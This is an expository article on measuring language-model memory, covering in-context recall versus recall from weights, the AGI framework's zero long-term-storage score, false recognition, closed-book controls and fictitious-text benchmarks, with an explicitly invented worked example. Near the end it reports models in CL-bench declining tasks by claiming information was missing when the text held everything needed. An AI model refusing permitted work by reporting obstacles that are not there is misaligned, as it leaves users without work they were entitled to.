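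Suppose two people each recall 9 of 12 words immediately, but after a delay one recalls 8 and the other 2. Only the delayed score shows the second person's problem. According to *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026), on a 16-word test, rapid forgetting over 10 and 30 minutes is the most sensitive sign for telling patients with mild Alzheimer's disease from healthy older people. Some problems take longer to appear. *Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting Can Become Apparent Within 3–8 Hours of Wakefulness* found that patients with a form of epilepsy that affects memory forgot unusually fast several hours after learning.

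Tests of general knowledge need no word list because they cover facts that people learned long ago, such as the capital of Hungary. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, treats knowledge, short-term memory, and long-term storage and retrieval as separate abilities.

### A delay inside the context window

A model's representations of earlier words don't decay with time, as *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out. If someone gives a model "patience, notion, movie" and waits half an hour before asking for the words, their keys and values don't change. Filling the wait with arithmetic problems adds tokens that may compete for attention, but it can't interrupt rehearsal because the model doesn't need to rehearse.

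*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) applied memory tests from psychology to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model recognised 100% of the words it had seen, immediately and after arithmetic problems.

A short delay before the test can improve a language model's recall. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty", and then tested whether it could complete a sentence about Paul. Accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten repetitions, then slowly declined. It fell much further when the text in between contained ten new facts about the same people. A distracting task in the context can therefore measure interference, but it doesn't show whether the model has stored the list anywhere outside the context.

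In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to 20, the longest in the test. Asking the models to imitate people with limited memories made little consistent difference.

Another condition, which took the text away, worked better. A model read the material and saved up to four short notes, and a second call to the model received only the notes and the question. A similarity score measured how closely the distribution of the models' scores matched the human one, with 1 meaning they were identical. If 20 digits is the maximum score, a model that always reaches it has a similarity of about 0.34. The notes raised Qwen3-8B's similarity on this task by 0.61. However, the models didn't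 always forget the same things as people.

A test can also lose its memory component when researchers adapt it for models. In one test of spatial working memory, a person searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes they have already opened. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models the full history of moves, because a model has no access to earlier moves unless they are in its context. They acknowledge that this replaces remembering with reading. Eleven people scored 0.900 without the history and 0.981 with it, so remembering had been most of their difficulty. Several models scored near zero on the hard version with pictures, even with the history. Adding a text description of the boxes, which contained no new information, raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989.

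Names borrowed from psychology can hide this change. *RAIL* (2026), a set of tests for models that process sound, includes "associative memory", which the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory counts as a form of long-term storage. In one example, a recording defines made-up words, and the model must answer questions about them while the recording is still in its input. A correct answer shows that the model can use the recording, but not that it has learned the words.

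### The zero for long-term storage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid this problem by testing long-term storage in a new session. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Their framework adapts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory into ten abilities worth 10 points each, four of which concern memory or knowledge.

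| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Working memory | Pick out the three nonsense words from a list of four words and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term storage | Name the words from a list of 10 to 20 after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |

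The low working-memory scores come from sound and images. Both models scored the full 2 points for text. On retrieval, both scored 4 out of 6 for producing ideas and names quickly, and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. To earn those 4 points, a model must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the framework's authors, reports that GPT-5 did so on more than 30%.

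Remembering a word list in context counts as working memory for text, while recalling facts from the weights is split between general knowledge and retrieval. Tests of long-term storage measure whether a model can move new information from a conversation into a lasting store, so a model can do well at both kinds of recall and still score zero for storage.

The pass mark for the word list is 90% on two measures: the share of the list that the model names, and the share of its answers that were really on the list. With a 20-word list, a model could pass by naming 18 of the words and adding two wrong ones. It must answer in a new session with external tools switched off. An ordinary transformer then has the list in neither its context nor its weights, so it can only guess. The 48-hour delay makes no difference, because a new session one second later would have the same effect. These systems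 score zero because their weights never stored the list, not because they learned the words and then forgot them.

Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the original scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a separate framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). A 2026 model with fixed weights would presumably also score zero for storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, however well it did on the eight-needle test.

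### Do notes count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a strength in one ability can hide a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, if developers put a whole codebase in a long context, the model will seem to have learned it. The researchers say this takes a lot of computation, can overload attention and doesn't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

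The last objection has weakened as context windows have grown. Kfir and Kfir assumed that a personal assistant would handle 30,000 tokens of conversation a day. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens would hold 35 days of it. That is still much less than a year, and the system would have to supply the text again in each new session.

Excluding notes and search tools is more controversial. People rely on diaries and shopping lists, and a user who gets the right grocery list back may not care where the system stored it. The rules do allow GPT-5 to take the tests in a mode where it can write out intermediate reasoning, which could equally count as using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness elsewhere. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) argues that an outside store can count as extended working memory if a model can consult it quickly at every step. It compares this to experts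 who extend their working memory through fast access to what they have learned.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude aids such as search tools because they want to test each ability separately. They argue that these tools hide two weaknesses: models can't reliably access the facts in their weights, and they have no lasting, continually updated memory of their own experiences. They think looking up documents is no substitute for a memory that combines experiences and supports learning. For that kind of memory, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the weights, such as an adapter.

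Banning tools makes sense for testing what the network itself has learned, just as a clinician would take away a patient's notebook before a memory test. It makes less sense for testing a complete product. One sample task tests whether a model still uses the Oxford comma a week after a user requested it. A saved note could be enough for that, whereas a new skill might require practice that changes the weights. The rules ban tools such as internet search but don't make clear whether a product's saved memories count as a tool.

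*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats whether memory and tool conditions are comparable as an open question. It also questions whether test items measure the same ability in machines as in people. Results from human tests can't settle either point, because people don't have a context window.

### Recognition and false memories

Even when a list is in the context, the type of question affects what a test measures. To recite the list, a model has to produce the words. In a recognition test, it has to judge whether particular words were on the list, which includes rejecting words that weren't.

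Cao and colleagues tested recognition with lists that tend to create false memories in people. After studying words such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing", people often remember "needle", which wasn't on the list. After studying 120 words from eight such lists, GPT-4.1 wrongly recognised 11.4% of the unseen related words and 5.3% of other unseen words. Each list had one unseen related word, so 11.4% is about one mistake per eight lists. The two smaller models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, rejected all the unseen related words, so the evidence for a human-like effect in language models is weak.

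The researchers also used lists of 32 to 40 facts about people and places, such as "The lawyer is in the park". Accuracy declined somewhat unevenly as the lists grew. They count this decline as a similarity to people, but the human studies they cite found little or no decline in recognition once experimenters controlled for delay and attention.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairs of invented objects and places, then answered 1,960 questions, half of them about new combinations of the same items. Each object and place appeared in 1 to 20 pairs. As this number rose, the model still recognised at least 97% of the real pairs, but false recognition of new combinations rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The model recognised the individual items but often failed to detect that they had not been paired.

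False recognition also rose as the test went on and the context filled with earlier questions. To separate memory from a tendency to answer "yes", psychologists use

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of studied items recognised, $F$ the share of new items falsely recognised, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that said "yes" to everything equally often would score zero. From the first 280 questions to the last 280, $H$ rose from 95.5% to 99.0%, while $F$ rose from 12.7% to 64.9%. The value of $d'$ fell from 2.83 to 1.92. A test that asked only about studied pairs would have recorded an improvement.

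The effect of position depends on the test too. GPT-4.1 recognised words from 12-word lists perfectly at every position, whereas Janik found that GPT-J completed facts best when they were near the beginning or end of a list of up to 20. Several Pythia models showed the same U-shaped curve, although the smallest had no advantage for the last items. Newer models may still have this effect, since completing a fact is harder than recognising a word, and perfect scores can't reveal differences between positions.

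Janik suggests that models learn these patterns from human writing, which may reflect how human memory works. Elaboration and spaced repetition also helped GPT-J, as they help people. But Chowdhury's untrained transformer gave the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle, so human writing probably isn't the only cause of the curve.

### Working memory, episodic memory or a written page?

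The context window is often compared to working memory, the limited store people use to keep information in mind while they work with it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic defines it this way. The comparison fits because the information is available for the current task and usually disappears afterwards. But it is misleading about capacity, since people can hold only a few items and a model can repeat 20 digits without error.

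People also choose what to keep in working memory and can change it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), by contrast, describes the standard context window as a passive, read-only buffer. "Append-only" might be more accurate, because a model that writes out its reasoning adds text it can use later but can't erase what came before.

Episodic memory is a better match for questions about what happened and when. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) asked people and two Llama 3.1 models which of two 50-word passages came first in Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Both did poorly when the passages were close together and better when they were far apart. The models did about as well after the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models weren't relying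 mainly on the plot. A single attention head recovered information about each passage's original position.

However, the people had finished the novel up to 30 days earlier, while the models had all of it in their context. Human episodic memories last from one day to the next but lose detail. A model's cached keys and values lose nothing, but a new session starts without them.

In a word-list test, a model's context is most usefully compared to a written page. Someone with the list in front of them can solve arithmetic problems for half an hour and still read out every word, though they may be unable to recall any once the page is gone. But a model can't search its context as carefully as a person can search a page. A patient reader with the novel open could find both passages and always say which came first, while the Llama models made mistakes even with the whole text available.

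## How should a test separate the two?

If a model reads that Budapest is the capital of Hungary and then names the capital correctly, it could have used the text or its weights. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes this point about standard question sets such as SQuAD, where a good score with the passage can't show whether the answers came from the passage, stored knowledge or guessing. It proposes asking the same questions with no evidence, with the full text, with whatever a search system retrieves, and with only the evidence needed for the answer.

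### Asking the questions without the text

The simplest control is a closed-book run. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used one to filter the questions in its benchmark, which has 24 invented case files about crimes, patients and financial investigations, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) first tried to answer all 1,604 questions without the files. The researchers then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models got right, leaving 1,414.

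The cases are fictional, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. They must have guessed them or worked them out from general knowledge and the wording of the questions. Luck alone would produce some of these successes, since three models each choosing one of six options at random would give at least two right answers 7.4% of the time. A correct closed-book answer therefore shows that a question doesn't require the text, but not that the weights contain the fact.

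On the remaining questions, Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book floor of 5.7%, compared with 22.4% for the best model that had the whole case file. The floor underestimates how guessable the questions are, because the researchers had kept only questions that most of these same models failed. A model not used in the filtering would give a fairer estimate.

A closed-book run also can't show why a model fails when it has the text. When the researchers gave two models only the entries needed for each answer, average accuracy rose from 17.8% to 38.4%. Finding the evidence was thus a large part of the difficulty, but the models still got most questions wrong when they didn't have to search for it. Those errors came from reading and reasoning.

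The gap between the two conditions is larger in *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 texts and 1,899 tasks. A model might have to decide a case under the laws of an invented country or write a program in a new language. GPT-5.1 had the best score of ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks with the texts, but it solved less than 1% without them.

This is good evidence that the tasks depend on the texts, but the closed-book figure is less decisive than it looks, because an answer passes only if it meets every requirement, and a task has 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, would also pass fewer than 1% of tasks with that many requirements. The weights could therefore help with many requirements and still produce almost no complete solutions.

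Strict scoring also hides partial success when the model has the text in context. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements in CL-bench but passed only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by missing a single requirement in each. Three-quarters of those misses concerned local rules, such as a prescribed label for a certain kind of error, rather than facts. A low score on CL-bench is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and a memory test should score each item separately.

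*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that replacing the text with irrelevant text, rather than leaving it out, can give a misleading baseline, even though the model then has about as much to read in both conditions. The experiment used BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that people normally answer by searching the web. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average fell to 6.2% when they could search a collection stripped of every document that supported the answer. Irrelevant results had led the models away from answers they could give unaided. A test that used such material as its baseline would therefore underestimate what the weights contribute and overestimate what the text contributes.

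### Items that the weights can't contain

Invented facts and random lists avoid most of this problem, because training can't have supplied the answers. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) inserts invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels about 2 million tokens long. Training may have taught a model the novels but not these additions. The insertions are meant to prevent "parametric memory leakage", the paper's term for a model answering a question about a real text from its weights. The paper uses novels instead of artificial filler because filler lacks the coherence of a continuous story.

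For CL-bench, experts invented material, altered real material, or took it from specialised and very recent sources. The last method gives the weakest guarantee that the material is new to a model, since a newer model may have trained on those sources. LiveBrowseComp uses obscure facts published within the previous 90 days, and every model tested scored below 2% without tools. On the older BrowseComp questions, the best model reached 44.5%. The low scores on LiveBrowseComp will last only until developers train models on newer text.

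A published set of invented questions can also end up in training data. A program that draws a new random list for every test avoids this.

Researchers who train their own models can instead keep the facts out of the weights. Cohen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama on anonymised text. Without the passages, it answered 1.9% of SQuAD questions, compared with 39.7% for its counterpart trained on the original text. Researchers can't use this method to test a model that somebody else has trained.

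### Changing facts that the model knows

A tester can also edit a passage so that it contradicts a known fact, as in the tests of CLIK's adapters. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, applied this idea to four existing sets of questions with long texts. They first tested GPT-4o closed-book, and it gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, 35% in 2WikiMQA and 27% in MuSiQue. They attribute such answers to models having memorised the benchmarks. The answers could also come from ordinary knowledge, since a model can know an answer without having seen the question.

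They then rewrote the questions' supporting texts as follows:

1. A reasoning model answers a reworded version of the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A search uses that reasoning to find the parts of the text that support the answer.
3. The model tries the question again with only those parts. If it fails, the search continues.
4. A model writes several versions of the evidence that contradict the original, and the researchers keep the one that a score based on perplexity rates as the strongest contradiction.

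To test whether it mattered that the new evidence contradicted what models had learned in training, they also made a version of HotpotQA in which a model replaced each answer with a random one and changed the evidence to match. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

| Model | Original text | Random new answer | Chosen to contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 50 | 42 |
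| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 60 | 41 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 54 | 42 | 48 |

Most of the fall appears when the new answer is random, and contradicting the models' knowledge adds between 0 and 10 points to the fall for four of these five models. Fang and colleagues are only partly justified in interpreting the lower scores as more faithful measurements of how well the models use a text. Some of the lost points probably came from answers recalled from the weights, but a rewritten passage can also be harder to use, for example if another part of the text still supports the old answer. On MuSiQue, where models had the least success without the text, the smallest Qwen model improved from 23% to 33% after the rewriting. Giving the new answer can therefore show that a model used the edited passage, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much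 the model had relied on its weights.

### Real texts and matching fictitious ones

A better comparison changes the names and numbers in a text but keeps the questions and reasoning the same. Some earlier studies compared real and fictitious texts with different questions, so one set could have been harder. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by turning the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles into templates. The articles cover famous topics, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, that models have almost certainly seen in training.

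Each template has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200, and the researchers produced ten fictitious versions of every question. They replaced people, places, organisations, dates and quantities, and wrote rules to keep each text consistent. If an article gives the number of dead, injured and total casualties, the new numbers must still add up. The rules also keep events in the same order and lifespans realistic. An AI model drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the questions and answers. The researchers also searched the web to check that the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

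One fictitious text states that Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and that the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" dates from 1949. When asked how many years passed between the two events, a small OLMo model answered 9 instead of 11, even though the text contained all the information it needed.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, from a Llama with 8 billion weights to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told them to use only the document. The table shows how accuracy changed from the real texts to the fictitious ones.

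| Type of question | Change across the nine models, in points | Statistically significant falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with a new correct answer | −6.5 to −8.1 | 9 models |
| Answer stated in the text, with a new correct answer | −1.9 to −9.3 | 6 models |
| Reasoning, with the same correct answer | −6.0 to +1.5 | 3 models |

The largest fall for any single type of reasoning was 15.7 points, for a 7-billion-weight OLMo on questions that required inference rather than calculation. Across all the questions, including some that the text doesn't answer, the models lost 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the fictitious texts, but its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

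When models fail on fictitious texts, they seldom seem to be skipping the text and giving the answer they remember. They gave the real answer, such as the real number of years, in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failed reasoning questions. The invented names could help explain this low rate, because a text about Velanthor contains no familiar name to prompt a model to recall the real country. The researchers therefore also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%.

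Familiarity seems to help models even when they don't copy a remembered answer. A model that misreads a real text may still answer correctly from what it learned about the subject in training, but it can't do this when the text is fictitious. The low rates don't rule this out, since a model can use remembered facts when they agree with the text and follow the text when they don't. Familiar facts may also be easier to keep apart and combine. For one Qwen model, changing only the numbers and dates lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on questions whose correct answer stayed the same. The names were unchanged and a remembered answer would still have been right, so the loss of usable remembered facts probably doesn't explain the drop.

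Tighidet and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. In one OLMo model, they found no clear relationship between how often the names in a text appeared in the training data and how much accuracy fell. All the topics were famous, so the test is weak evidence about obscure ones.

In seven models, accuracy fell as the researchers replaced more of the real details with invented ones. In six of them, it was lowest when they replaced 50% to 80% of the details, and less than a point higher when they replaced all of them. Partly edited texts may be harder than fully edited ones because the context conflicts with the weights as well as being unfamiliar, but a difference this small could be chance.

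Scores on real texts are therefore likely to overstate retention in context by a few points. Scores on fictitious texts are a cleaner measure, but they also reflect the difficulty of handling strange names. Common words in a random order avoid both problems, because only the order is new to the model.

### Controls for recall from the weights

A test of recall from the weights must instead keep the answer out of the context. The tester should start a new session for each question and switch off search, saved memories and note files. LiveBrowseComp reports that MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points on the BrowseComp questions with search switched on, so a score with search would have greatly overstated what its weights contain.

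The facts must also predate the end of the model's training data, because a wrong answer about a later event isn't a failure to recall. Facts that don't change, such as historical dates, are safer. A model may correctly recall a film's box-office total from its training data and be marked wrong because the total has since risen.

A test should ask for each fact in more than one wording, as Calderon and colleagues' work on stored but inaccessible facts showed. Rewording can change a score considerably even when the text is available. When Fang and colleagues reworded the 2WikiMQA questions without changing their meaning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83% to 50%, but Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80%. They interpret the falls as a sign that models had memorised the questions, but memorisation can't explain the rises. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the effect of wording by including EntityQuestions,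 whose questions all follow fixed templates, so that differences in difficulty depend more on the facts than on the phrasing.

The scoring should distinguish an incomplete answer from a wrong one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) does this in a closed-book test of obscure facts for which sources give more than one verified account. Recall is complete if the model gives every account and nothing false, and partial if it gives only some of them and nothing false. Any false answer counts as a failure. If $C$ and $P$ are the shares of complete and partial answers, then

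$$K = \frac{C}{C+P}$$

measures how complete the successful answers are. A model with 30% complete answers, 20% partial ones and 50% failures would have a $K$ of 0.6.

### A worked example

The following test and all its results are invented. A program draws 1,000 different words at random from a pool of 5,000 common ones. The model reads the list and then must name the word that came right after a given cue word, such as "notion". Each question gets its own session, so that earlier questions and answers can't help.

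To measure the effect of position, the tester divides each list into ten bands of 100 words. One list has too few words for the 200 questions needed per band, so the program draws 20 lists and the tester asks ten questions about each band of each list. The tester then asks all 2,000 questions again without the lists.

Guessing would add almost nothing to the score. The answer can't be the cue itself, so a model guessing at random from the pool would be right once in 4,999 attempts on average. A model guessing only from the words on the list, with no information about their order, would be right once in 999 attempts. Over 2,000 questions, these models would average 0.4 and 2 correct answers.

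If accuracy in one band is 90%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points either way. A difference between bands needs to be larger than that. If true accuracy were 90% everywhere, the best and worst of the ten bands would still differ by about 6.5 points on average, through chance alone.

The margin also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same list may not be. Moharir and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.07 between questions about the same case file. With about 59 questions per file, their 1,414 questions were worth only about 280 independent ones. The same correlation would raise the margin here from 4 points to about 5. If the tester had used only two lists, with 100 questions per band about each, the margin would be nearly 12 points, so using many lists is worth the small extra effort.

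Now suppose that the tester compares the random lists with a famous one, such as the chemical elements in order. Let $A_1$ be accuracy with the text and $A_0$ accuracy without it. The share of the possible gain that the text produced is

$$g = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

| List | With the text | Without the text | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 98% | 95% | (0.98 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.60 |
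| Random | 97% | 0% | (0.97 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.97 |

The famous list has the higher score with the text, but the model could answer 95% of its questions from the weights, so only the other 5% could show whether the model used the text. The result for the famous list is also fragile, because a one-point change in the score with the text would move the share from 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.4. With the random list, every question measures retention in context.

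The share is a net figure, so a text that corrects eight answers and spoils two gets the same share as one that corrects six and spoils none. The tester should therefore compare the answers question by question. A low share can also mean that the task is hard. GPT-5.1's share on CL-bench is about 0.23, although it could solve almost none of the tasks without the texts.

Wrong answers are also informative. A word two places after the correct one suggests that the model found the right part of the list, while a word from another band suggests that it didn't.

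### What can still distort the result

A model that reasons before it answers may write out part of the list, so those words appear again near the end of the context. The test then no longer measures recall from their original position. The best solution is to test the same model with reasoning on and off, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and to report both scores. Reasoning doesn't remove the advantage of familiar material. For the smaller GPT-OSS model that Tighidet and colleagues tested, the gap between real and fictitious texts was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort.

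The model has to copy every token of a word correctly, so a word that splits into more tokens gives it more chances to make a mistake. An invented name such as "Velanthor" probably takes several tokens, which may account for some of the fall on fictitious texts. Tokenizers differ between models, so the pool should contain only words that are a single token for every model in the comparison, including with a space or comma in front.

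Refusals can look like forgetting, as in Chroma's experiment with repeated words. Asking for one word at a time makes refusals less likely. Models also differ in how often they abstain. In RECON, where the prompt allowed abstention, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 37.6% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on 4.7%, yet Gemini had twice the accuracy. In CL-bench, models that declined a task usually responded that information was missing, although the text contained everything the task required. A tester should therefore count refusals, abstentions and wrong answers separately.

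If a test uses edited facts, the model may also ignore a false passage that it could still use, as the conflict experiments showed, so the question should ask what the passage says. A random word list avoids this problem because there is no true version that the model could give instead.
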